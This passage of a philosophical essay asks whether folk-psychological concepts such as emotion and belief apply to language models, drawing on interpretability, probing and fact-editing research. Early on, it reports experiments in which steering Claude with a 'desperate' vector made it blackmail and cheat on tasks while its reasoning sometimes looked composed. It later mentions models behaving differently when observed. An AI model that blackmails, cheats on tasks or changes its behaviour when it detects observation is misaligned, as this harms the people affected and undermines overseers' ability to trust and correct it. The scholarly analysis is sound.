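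This last observation matters because it concerns the state's causes as well as its effects. It also comes fairly close to the case Schulz and Scheuber propose, in which tools keep failing while nothing names the state. The match is imperfect because Claude writes out its reasoning, and its own remarks about running out of options could be what activates the vector.

The experimenters also measured preferences. They had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use to rank players. If one activity is rated d points above another, the probability of choosing it is

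P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. If two activities had equal ratings, changing one's rating by these amounts would make Claude choose it about 77% of the time in the blissful case and about 15% in the hostile case.

These shifts are large, but they don't correspond to a change of mood. The experimenters added the vector to the words describing one activity, which is rather like calling that activity blissful, whereas someone in a good mood tends to look more kindly on everything, including the alternatives. The blackmail experiment is closer to the folk concept of emotion, because the vector changed what Claude did while the situation stayed the same.

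The blackmail and cheating experiments come closest of these results to showing a realised state, but they tested only one model, and its developer ran them. Hollowell's replication didn't include steering.

### Does steering only follow the word?

A sceptic can reply that none of this is surprising. All the model ever does is write, and the "desperate" vector came from stories about desperate people, so adding it makes the model write in ways that fit the word "desperate".

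This explains much of the evidence. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) steered models in 12 directions around a circle formed by valence and arousal. Steering along the arousal axis made replies more or less intense but hardly changed how pleasant they were. Steering towards either pleasant or unpleasant writing also raised its arousal. The paper points out that people, too, rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant language as more arousing than neutral language, so the steered models reproduced a pattern in emotional writing, as the sceptic would expect. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* had three people rate 80 steered sentences for tone and coherence without knowing how each had been produced. Such ratings can show that the writing sounds angry, but not that anything besides the writing has changed.

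The cheating experiment is harder for the sceptic to explain. When Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the "calm" vector, Claude had outbursts, some in capital letters. When they added the "desperate" vector, it cheated as much as it had with "calm" subtracted, but its reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. If the "desperate" vector worked by making Claude imitate desperate prose, we would expect its prose to change at least as much as its decisions.

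The sceptic could then say that the vector makes Claude imitate what desperate characters do as well as how they talk, since many desperate people in stories and news reports cheat and blackmail. This is probably correct, but it concedes most of the argument from human text, because the model would be using a role it learned from text to determine what the assistant does. It would also still be sending the blackmail email, even if it did so in imitation of a desperate character.

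The remaining part of the objection is that the vector may play only some of the role that desperation plays in people. "Desperate measures" is a stock phrase, so the link between desperation and cheating may be little more than an association between words. Desperate people also accept bad terms, take long shots when they are losing and stop double-checking their work. Experimenters could test whether the vector produces these changes in tasks where nobody would think of the word. They could also add vectors for ideas that aren't emotions, such as "unscrupulous" or "resourceful". If those raised the rate of blackmail by as much and otherwise had the same effects, we would learn little from the experiment about desperation in particular.

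### How winning and losing would feel

People usually choose what they expect to feel good about. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested whether this holds for language models, using only what the models wrote. They asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12 in a 50:50 gamble, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They also had the models choose between gambles and sure amounts. A second study replaced the pounds with percentage changes in share prices.

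They fitted curves of this form to the ratings:

strength of feeling = β × (amount)^ρ

Here β sets the overall strength, and gains and losses can have different values of β and ρ. If ρ is 1, winning ten times as much feels ten times as good. In people, ρ is usually below 1, because each extra pound matters less than the one before. The standard human estimate, based on people's choices, is 0.88, which makes ten times the money worth about 7.6 times as much. For the nine post-trained models, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37. At 0.2, ten times the money feels only about 1.6 times as good. The models gave every win nearly the same high rating.

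In the same task, people rate gains and losses about equally strongly, but eight of the nine post-trained models had a larger β for gains. Gemini 3 Flash put wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway down.

Both patterns depended on how the question was asked. When Marks and Vollberg had two of the models rate all the outcomes in a single prompt, the ratings became nearly proportional to the amount of money, with ρ between 0.87 and 0.98. In one model, gains no longer had a stronger effect on the ratings than losses, and in the other, losses had a slightly stronger effect than gains.

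The models' choices mostly depended on the sums of money. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure amount. People tend to weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain when they choose, whereas the models weighed it between 0.88 and 1.59 times as heavily. A formula that used a model's own ratings did not reliably explain its choices better than one that used the sums of money. The ratings did explain one model's choices better when its earlier ratings were included in the prompt, but this advantage disappeared once the formula based on money could vary between simulated participants.

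So folk psychology predicted badly here. How the models said they would feel predicted their choices no better than the amounts alone did. Marks and Vollberg caution that feelings and choices might still draw on the same underlying values, because a choice always presents outcomes side by side, while the odd ratings mostly appeared when models saw one outcome at a time.

The ratings are also only self-reports. The models gave them in response to a prompt that described them as study participants, and nobody examined their activations. The "desperate" vector influenced Claude's behaviour even when its writing showed no sign of desperation, so a model's account of its feelings may be a poor guide to whatever states it has.

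The preference for gains may come from the training text. Marks and Vollberg note that positive emotion words are more common than negative ones across languages, even though bad events usually affect people more than good ones do. A model that learned about feelings from how people talk would pick up that bias. This is another example of the description route, like GPT-4o's predictions that people would gamble rationally. A base model, Llama 3.1 405B, also rated gains more strongly, which suggests that post-training isn't the whole cause. But that result came from earlier data with slightly different prompts, and Marks and Vollberg treat it as preliminary.

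### If emotion is not one kind of thing

Paul Griffiths divides emotion into automatic reactions, slower states and social constructions, which makes it harder to say what a match between models and people would mean. In his 1997 book *What Emotions Really Are*, he argued that a category is useful to science if what researchers learn from some of its members carries over to the rest. He compared emotion to the old category of "superlunary" objects, which covered everything beyond the moon's orbit. These objects exist, but their being beyond the moon gives them nothing in common that an astronomer could study.

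The automatic reactions are hard to overrule, so someone who knows a spider is harmless may still jump. Guilt and jealousy depend more on what a person believes, and can shape plans for months. Griffiths's example of a social construction was "being a wild pig", a condition among the Gururumba of New Guinea in which men run around looting and attacking bystanders. The men are acting out a role their culture provides, but they sincerely believe they can't control their behaviour.

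The emotion maps of Claude and Gemma put terror, guilt and jealousy in a single space, arranged by pleasantness and arousal. Human ratings do too, because raters use the everyday category of emotion. The match therefore shows that the models learned how people sort emotions. If Griffiths is right, this sorting misdescribes the mechanisms in people, and a perfect match would mean the models had learned the same mistake.

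The category "emotion" could even fit a model better than it fits people. A model has no adrenaline or inherited threat response, so all its emotions might be the same sort of thing, namely variables it learned for predicting what a character will do next. Emotion would then be a single kind in the model, although it is several in people. Alternatively, all the model's emotions might be social constructions in Griffiths's sense, since a chatbot that acts angrily is playing a part it learned from a culture. Either way, narrower concepts could still apply. Desperation could play its usual role in Claude even if "emotion" were a useless category for describing Claude as a whole.

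There is little evidence about this so far. Wang and colleagues found that the circuits for six emotions shared about 6% of their neurons and 45% of their attention heads, so the emotions seem to have partly separate mechanisms. But Griffiths classed all six as automatic reactions, so we can't tell from this result whether guilt or jealousy would work differently.

Researchers could test for something like Griffiths's spider case by repeating the painkiller prompts with an added sentence explaining that the message is a drill and nobody has taken anything. In a person, reflexive fear might outlast the explanation, while guilt over a mistake should mostly fade once the person learns there was no mistake. If activation of Claude's "afraid" and "guilty" vectors both dropped as soon as it read the relevant explanation, that would suggest it lacks the division Griffiths found in people.

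## Do language models have beliefs in the everyday sense?

In folk psychology, emotions and desires lead to actions only in combination with beliefs. A blackmailer, for example, has to believe that the victim has a secret. If language models had no beliefs, very little of the folk account would be true of them. Long before chatbots became popular, three philosophers argued that a certain kind of neural network can't contain beliefs, because of how it stores information.

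### Henry's keys and Clouseau's butler

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) starts from how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. Common sense treats beliefs as separable, in that a person can gain or lose one and keep the rest. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Common sense also treats beliefs as having meanings, and their effects as depending on those meanings.

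Common sense also allows each belief to have effects on its own. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and taken the morning train back. Clouseau also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. When he does, we assume there is normally a fact about which belief led him to that conclusion. It could be one or both, and he may have known for weeks that the hotel was closed without using that belief to reach his conclusion.

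### Sixteen sentences in one network

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". They coded each sentence as sixteen ones and zeros, half for the animal and half for what it supposedly has. These sixteen inputs x fed four hidden units h, which fed a single output:

hⱼ = s(Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ)

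output = s(Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ + c)

The w's and v's are weights, the b's and c are constants, and s maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights and constants together make 73 adjustable numbers. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

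The information that dogs have fur is hard to locate in this network. The code for that sentence switches on eight of the sixteen inputs, so the weights from the other eight contribute nothing. But every weight that contributes also helps with other sentences, because the codes for different words overlap, as those for "fur" and "paws" do. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about dogs' fur affected the network's output for a sentence about cats.

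They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". B's weights differed from A's in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new sentence. If the networks had stored sentences separately, B would have been A with one item added. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues could find no other shared feature that a theory of networks could describe. In folk psychology, by contrast, one can generalise about people who believe that dogs have fur.

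Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory works like Network A, then nothing in people's heads is a belief, and beliefs, like caloric, don't exist. They didn't claim that human memory does work that way. They also limited the argument to networks that spread information widely, whose hidden units have no individual meanings, and which scientists propose as theories of the mind rather than of the brain's wiring.

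### Can beliefs overlap and still be separate?

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that the weights might contain a separable code that nobody had noticed, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. Forster and Saidel (1994) claimed to have a concrete counterexample in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*. They read the argument as assuming that when the units and connections that store one item are active, every other item stored in them must be active too. Egan (1995) says in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that Forster and Saidel's network spread each item out but still allowed someone to add or delete a single one.

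An even smaller network, with two weights and no hidden units, shows how this is possible. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where a positive number means "true" and a negative number means "false". Let the code for "Dogs have fur" be (1, 1) and the code for "Fish have legs" be (1, −1). With weights (0, 1), the outputs are 1 and −1, so the network gets both right. These weights are a sum of two parts:

(0, 1) = (½, ½) + (−½, ½)

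The part (½, ½) contributes 1 to the answer about dogs, and the part (−½, ½) contributes −1 to the answer about fish. Neither part affects the other answer. Reversing the sign of the fish part changes the weights to (1, 0) and the answer about fish to 1, which means that fish have legs. Both weights have changed, but the answer about dogs is still 1. So two facts can share all their weights and still be separable and individually active.

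This works perfectly only because the two codes are at right angles. The codes in Network A overlap, so changing one answer would usually disturb others. Critics also objected that no part of Forster and Saidel's network was really both separate and spread out. But the example shows that we can't infer from shared weights alone that a network has no separate beliefs.

Egan thought the argument failed even if no such parts could be found. A gene can cause sickle-cell anaemia even though its chemical structure is of no special interest to a biochemist. Similarly, a belief could cause an action even if the theory of networks had no name for whatever makes it up. Egan concluded that folk psychology is compatible with any kind of network. That seems too strong to me, because if no discovery about the inside of a network could count against its having beliefs, none could count in favour of it either.

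In *Two Contrasts*, Dennett (1991) questioned whether folk psychology is a theory about inner states. He called it a craft, a set of skills for predicting what people will do, and distinguished it from people's "ideology" about the craft, which may well be false. According to the University of Hong Kong course notes *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism*, he compared someone with the skill but a false ideology to a pilot who flies well with the wrong theory of flight. The notes also give the example of John, who believes that sheep don't dissolve in water, although he has never thought about it. It would be odd to look for that belief as a separate item in his brain.

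Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, defends a similar view of people. Neuroscientists have linked a single brain region to reading words, recognising animals and handling objects by sight or touch, so the everyday categories don't match the brain's parts. Dewhurst thinks this doesn't threaten folk psychology, because folk psychology describes what whole people do, not the mechanisms that make them do it.

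Dennett and Dewhurst are right that much everyday talk of belief involves no claims about mechanisms. But the question in the Clouseau case, which of two beliefs someone acted on, also matters in everyday practice and not only in philosophers' theories of it. Juries and spouses care a great deal about the answer.

### Changing one fact

Chalmers distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active at the moment. He suggests that a neural network's weights would hold the dispositional beliefs and its activations the occurrent ones. Ramsey and colleagues had considered both places and argued that an activation pattern disappears as soon as the input changes, whereas someone can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials. The weights last, they argued, but the network's dispositions to give various answers are all mixed together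 in them.

Researchers can test whether facts are hopelessly mixed together in a language model. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a method for editing single facts. They treated part of one layer as a table that receives a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and returns information about it. They calculated a change to that layer's weights that would make the model place the tower in Rome. The edited model did so across many rewordings of the prompt, and mostly gave the same locations as before for other landmarks. As in the two-weight network, the edit changes many weights together but has little effect on most other facts.

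This counts against applying the 1990 argument directly to language models. But Henry's beliefs, though separable, still affect one another. If he became convinced that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, he would stop recommending it for a weekend in Paris. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether edits had similar effects, and found that the usual methods often left related facts unchanged. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. So the models could often infer the consequences of a fact stated there, while the edits seem to have changed something narrower than a belief.

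A successful edit also doesn't show where the model stored the original fact. Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers where a fact seemed to be stored were a poor guide to which layers were best to edit. An edit may therefore override a fact without removing it, as a note on the refrigerator could correct Henry without changing his memory.

Testing a case like Clouseau's requires a different experiment that identifies what was active on a particular occasion. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model was a bit like Clouseau in having two routes to one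 conclusion, and the researchers could estimate how much each contributed.

Their method replaces parts of the model with simpler parts that are easier to interpret, so the result depends on how faithful the replacement is. Also, an active feature for Texas represents the concept of Texas, not the proposition that Dallas is in Texas. Still, Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask which stored item had played a role in networks like theirs, and for this model that question has at least a partial answer.

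### Four conditions and a direction for truth

Separate, active pieces of information might still not be beliefs. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions in 2024, which Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise as follows:

- accuracy: the states should generally be true, where we would expect the system to have true beliefs;
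- coherence: they should fit together, so that the system doesn't hold both a claim and its negation;
- uniformity: they should work the same way across different subjects;
- use: the system should normally rely on them in producing its output.

Most researchers have looked for such states by training a probe to separate true sentences from false ones. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on models' activations for simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals. The probes classified 71% to 83% of new statements correctly, depending on the model. But the training statements were all affirmative, and Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the probes failed on negated ones, so they weren't detecting truth in general.

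Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later found that sufficiently large models separate true and false statements along a direction in their activations, and that this direction carries over from one set of statements to another. Shifting the activations along it could make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse. Friedman and Duede think these results support accuracy and uniformity.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained why the earlier probe had failed. They found two directions, a general one g and another p whose effect reverses when a sentence contains a negation. In their account, the activations for a sentence are roughly

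centre + t·g + t·n·p

where t is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and n is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that the centre is (0, 0), g is (1, 0) and p is (0, 2):

| Sentence | t | n | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) |

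A researcher who used only the affirmative sentences would find the direction (2, 4) from false to true. On this direction, "Paris is not in Japan" scores 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 and "Paris is not in France" scores 6, so the probe gets both wrong. With all four sentences, the average true sentence is at (1, 0) and the average false one is at (−1, 0). The direction becomes (2, 0), which classifies every sentence correctly.

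In the table, the second coordinate is positive for both sentences about France and negative for both about Japan. A simple interpretation is that it tracks whether Paris is in the country mentioned, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies this. Anyone who reads "Paris is not in Japan" needs to work out whether Paris is in Japan before judging the sentence. Friedman and Duede find it strange that a system should have a direction for truth that it uses in only some cases, since nothing in human belief seems to correspond to it. But if this interpretation is right, the model has both the intermediate step and the result, which is no stranger than a person having both.

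Newer results are encouraging but uneven. In 2025, Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements often carried over to negations, other logical combinations and question answering. But not every model they tested had a consistent direction for truth, and more capable models did better.

A more serious difficulty is that a probe for truth isn't necessarily a probe for belief. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a good probe for belief should classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. Researchers who label their sentences by the facts and count such cases as errors are testing for truth rather than belief. Friedman and Duede add that true sentences are usually also reasonable, widely known and accepted by experts, so the probe may have learned to detect any of these properties instead. Testing it on popular misconceptions would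 help to separate truth from what most people think.

Use remains the least settled of the four conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have internal representations, but think it is still unclear whether these guide action as beliefs do. Marks and Tegmark's experiment shows an effect on how a model classifies statements, which is a very small part of what people use beliefs for. The evidence would be stronger if shifting a model's representation of "the bridge is closed" towards true made the model plan a different route, reschedule lunch and warn the other travellers.

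### Whose belief is it?

A model also has to keep track of beliefs that it shouldn't act on. Suppose a barista in a story fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk while her back is turned. A model that predicts what she will tell the next customer has to represent her false belief that the jug contains oat milk.

In 2024 Wentao Zhu and colleagues trained probes on stories like this one. The probes predicted from a model's activations both whether a claim was true according to the character and whether it was true according to someone who knew everything that had happened. Steering the model along the directions from these probes changed how well it answered questions about what characters believed. The model therefore used separate information about the two points of view.

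Zhu and colleagues describe the all-knowing point of view as the model's own belief. I think this goes too far. The barista is fictional, and a reader who knows that the jug contains almond milk believes only that this is true in the story. A model would need to represent at least what the character believes, what is true in the story and what is true outside it, and only the last is a good candidate for the model's own belief.

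Mirac Suzgun and colleagues found a case where what a model has learned about the world seems to interfere with what it says about a user's beliefs. They had users state a belief and then ask whether they held it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. Models did better when the false belief belonged to a third person. A person who disagreed with you might make the same mistake by correcting you instead of answering your question. The errors might therefore be a sign that the model has beliefs of its own, but developers also train chatbots to correct users, and that habit alone could explain the result.

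The role-plays that Lampinen and colleagues studied make the problem harder, because answers about the topic under discussion flipped while answers to basic science questions mostly did not. If the flipped answers are beliefs, they belong to a character that lasted for one conversation. The science answers are better candidates for beliefs of the assistant, because they mostly stayed the same when the role changed.

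### Believing and accepting

A barrister may treat her client as innocent throughout a trial without believing that the client is innocent. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance. Friedman and Duede object to truth probes mainly because the probes can't distinguish acceptance from belief. Like a belief, an accepted claim influences what someone says, fits with other accepted claims and can be about any subject, so it could pass most of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests.

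Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to another, while acceptance depends on practical purposes. The barrister drops her acceptance when a friend asks over dinner what she really thinks. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to watch how a system behaves as they vary its training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can access.

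For example, an experimenter could tell an assistant that a hall has forty chairs and ask it to plan a concert. In some runs, the assistant would later find an invoice for thirty chairs. In others, it would learn that running out of chairs would be very expensive. If it believes there are forty, the invoice should change its estimate, and the expense alone should not. Double-checking wouldn't show that the assistant had accepted the number without believing it, because a person who firmly believes there are forty chairs might still count them again when a mistake would be expensive.

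Friedman and Duede take their inspiration from neuroscience research on weakly electric fish, which produce electric fields. Researchers first studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised only by watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces narrow, local ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism. They had missed it earlier because they didn't know what the fish did with the signals, and so had tested the wrong ones.

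The same problem arises for intentions. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can sometimes find the rhyme word among its active features before it writes the line. Iwan Williams doubts that this amounts to an intention, partly because alternative rhymes also affect how the line develops. A model that is going to end a line with "hat" may write one that would work equally well with "cat", whereas an intention is supposed to settle which word to use. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out a plan in a way that leaves them a fallback. We can't tell which description is better from the activations in one couplet, but we might be able to from behaviour over many tasks.

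Friedman and Duede are right about probes that see only isolated sentences. Their argument is less convincing against internal methods in general, because a researcher could apply a probe in every version of the chair experiment, as Lampinen and colleagues did with conversations. Behavioural evidence has weaknesses too. Friedman and Duede mention that models' reports about their own reasoning are often misleading, and that a model might act differently when it detects that someone is observing it. If an assistant answered "forty" in every version, examining its activations could help show whether it had ignored the invoice or decided not to mention it. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can be useful, but not that they should provide the main evidence about a model's beliefs.

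### A log of thoughts

Chalmers is more hopeful about looking inside models. He sets researchers the long-term goal of thought logging, or building a system that records a model's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. A log for the concert might show that the assistant believed there were forty chairs, had the goal of seating everyone, and assigned rain a probability of 0.2.

Working out what a language model believes is a version of an old philosophical problem. In 1974 David Lewis imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how we could work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Donald Davidson had already posed a harder version, in which we know only Karl's behaviour. Lewis's version was a thought experiment, since nobody knows every physical fact about a person, but researchers who study language models are almost in the position he imagined.

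Chalmers doesn't assume that the word "belief" would appear in the log. He calls designing better categories conceptual engineering. The new categories could include attitudes with no everyday name, and the objects of these attitudes could be maps or pictures instead of sentence-like propositions. A mouse's internal map of a maze, for instance, can be accurate or inaccurate even if no sentence expresses it. Chalmers calls all such states generalised propositional attitudes. They needn't be mental, so researchers can study them without deciding whether a model has a mind.

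Generalised attitudes are easier to find in a language model than beliefs in the everyday sense. Chalmers grants that even a thermostat plausibly has them, since it represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70. Finding them in a language model therefore wouldn't by itself vindicate the folk concept of belief. That would depend on how closely the engineered category resembled the folk one.

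Philosophers disagree about how closely something must match the common-sense idea of belief to count as a belief. Ramsey and colleagues quote William Lycan, who would give up large parts of what common sense says about belief without concluding that beliefs don't exist. On his view, "belief" points dimly at a natural kind that only a mature psychology will describe properly. Ramsey and colleagues answered that, by this standard, chemists should have said that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. They offered no precise rule of their own and admitted that the decision is a judgement call.

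### Real patterns

Dennett holds that discovering a hidden state would not settle whether a system has beliefs. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Stephen Stich quotes his claim that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not they "really" have beliefs and desires, because treating them as if they do is the most efficient way to predict their behaviour.

This may sound as if beliefs were merely convenient fictions, but Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed a test that not every convenient description passes. A pattern in some data is real if there is a way of describing the data that is shorter than listing them item by item. Suppose someone asks a model 1,000 yes-or-no questions, twenty about each of fifty facts, and half the answers are "yes". Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits. A list of fifty beliefs takes 50 bits and predicts every answer, but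 it will sometimes be wrong, so we have to add the exceptions. If a fraction e of the answers are exceptions, the total is about

50 + 1,000 × [−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)]

If 5% of the answers are exceptions, describing the answers by the beliefs plus a list of exceptions takes about 336 bits. That is shorter than listing every answer, so the beliefs are a real pattern in Dennett's sense. If 40% are exceptions, the description takes about 1,021 bits, and simply listing the answers would be shorter.

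If a model's answers change with its role, we have to list its beliefs separately for each role. That description is still much shorter than the data as long as there are few roles and many questions. Friedman and Duede mention a similar idea, that even people's beliefs are fragmented and different settings bring out different ones.

Dennett accepted that two different lists of beliefs might summarise the data equally well, with different exceptions, and that there would then be no further fact about which was correct. His view conflicts most clearly with the everyday concept on this point. Clouseau would call the butler a liar whether he was thinking of the hotel or the train, so a record of his verdict fits both explanations. Claude's answer, "Austin", similarly fits both the route through Texas and the direct one. Lindsey and colleagues could distinguish the two only because they intervened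 inside the model.

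## Would a network learn human concepts without human text?

Dennett thought that two observers could summarise someone's behaviour equally well with different lists of beliefs, but the AI safety researcher John Wentworth expects observers to end up with much the same concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the claim that most systems are simple when seen from a distance. To predict what the gas in a bottle will do a minute from now, you need to know its energy, its volume and the number of molecules, but almost nothing about where each molecule is. According to the hypothesis, everyday concepts mostly stand for summaries of this kind. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review on LessWrong of Wentworth's research, summarises the rest of the hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions.

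This would explain why language models have human concepts without attributing them to human text in particular. A network would learn the concept of a dog from text because dogs are a real grouping in the world, and it could learn the same concept from photographs. The argument from human text begins with a contrast between nature, which nobody built to fit human concepts, and language models, which learn from people. If Wentworth is right, this contrast is weaker than it looks, because many everyday concepts fit nature too. For example, physicists kept the concept of temperature, and folk biologists could tell horses from wolves.

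Both explanations predict that a language model will contain human concepts, so finding them doesn't support one over the other. Networks trained without any text would provide better evidence.

### What makes an abstraction natural

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one learner's concept must be translatable into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each agent explains the connection between the parts by a hidden variable, which statisticians call a latent. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

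- mediation: given Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ);
- redundancy: either part alone nearly determines Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both close to zero.

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁. An even chance between two possibilities is one bit of uncertainty.

The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the molecules in two well-separated regions of a container. Measuring either region gives the temperature of both. Once you know the temperature, knowing the exact movements in one region doesn't help you predict the movements in the other.

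Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural, it can be worked out from any latent of Bob's that also meets the mediation condition. This follows because anything both regions reveal must be something they share, and everything they share passes through Bob's latent.

They also proved that natural latents are the only mediating latents with this guarantee. Bob could always use X₁ as his latent, since anyone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. He could also use X₂. The guarantee therefore holds for Alice's latent only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

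### Two thousand coin flips

Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorems allow for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She considers every possible bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, because someone who knows it learns nothing about the second run from the first. But neither run determines the exact bias, since a run with 700 heads could easily come from a coin with a bias of 0.69 or 0.71.

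Each run does nearly determine a cruder fact, whether the coin favours heads or tails. Wentworth and Lorell use the run's median, which here is the more common face. The two runs will almost always have the same median unless the bias is very close to 0.5. A thousand flips fix the bias to within about 0.03, so only coins with a bias between about 0.47 and 0.53 are in doubt. These make up 6% of the possibilities and leave roughly one bit of uncertainty each, which averages to about 0.06 bits over all coins (0.058 by exact calculation).

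The theorem's error bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error:

0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

If Bob thinks in terms of a coin's exact bias and Alice only distinguishes coins that favour heads from coins that favour tails, Bob's concept determines Alice's to within 0.12 bits.

Strictly speaking, though, neither concept is a natural latent, since the bias fails the redundancy condition and the median fails the mediation condition. A run with 990 heads and a run with 510 heads have the same median but lead us to expect very different second runs. The two runs share nearly four bits of information, of which the median can hold only one. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth would capture more, but the rounded value would be in doubt near ten boundaries instead of one. Wentworth and Lorell informally count the bias of a die as approximately natural, since two long runs give nearly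 the same estimate of it. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open how finely a learner should divide the possibilities, and everyday concepts differ in how finely they divide them.

### A mood and a tally

Mood does better in the imaginary dialogue where a speaker is either angry or calm throughout, and is hostile in 80% of replies when angry and 10% when calm. X₁ is the first ten replies and X₂ is the next ten, and the example assumes they are independent given the mood. An observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about the mood and still has 0.60 bits after one reply, but only about 0.016 bits after ten, so mood is very nearly a natural latent.

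It follows that any network whose hidden variables fully account for the connection between the two sets of replies must contain almost all the information about the speaker's mood. This includes the network that merely counts hostile and civil replies, since its tally accounts for the connection. Anyone who knew the tally could work out the mood. The theorem guarantees that a translation from the network's variables to mood exists, but not that the network has a variable for mood or that a linear probe could find one.

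The theorem also doesn't single out the everyday concept from similar ones. If drunk speakers behaved exactly like angry ones, the natural latent would be belligerence rather than anger.

The assumptions are also demanding. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the two parts and agree on how to divide the world into those parts. People and networks often predict differently. For example, a network that had watched thousands of balls would not predict, as the students did, that the ball would keep curving. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist, and suggest only that minds will tend to converge on them when they do. Their reason is that a natural latent is the least a system needs to pass on in order to predict one part from the other, and the most it can learn without depending on any single part. Whether real networks behave this way is an empirical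 question.

### Chess without human games

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules but no human games, so it couldn't have picked up ideas from how people play or write about chess. In 2021, Thomas McGrath and colleagues probed it for a broad range of human chess concepts and showed when in training and where in the network it came to represent them. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* quotes their conclusion that the network acquires human chess knowledge as it trains.

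This is good evidence that a network can arrive at human concepts without human text. People invented the rules of chess, but they discovered by losing that an exposed king is dangerous, and AlphaZero could discover it the same way. The Othello network that computed the board from random legal moves is a similar case, although it learned something simpler.

The usual cautions about probes apply here. McGrath and colleagues looked for concepts that people already had, so their method couldn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge those concepts cover. Some of the same researchers later found concepts in AlphaZero that were new to grandmasters. Chess also gives every player the same board, pieces and goal, whereas in most of life learners observe and want different things.

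### Pictures and captions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave, and the hypothesis treats pictures and sentences as different shadows of the same world.

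Researchers tested this with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures with the closest activations in a vision network, and the ten other captions whose activations in a language model were closest to those of its caption. If three items appear on both lists, the picture's score is 0.3. On average, more capable language models matched the vision networks more closely.

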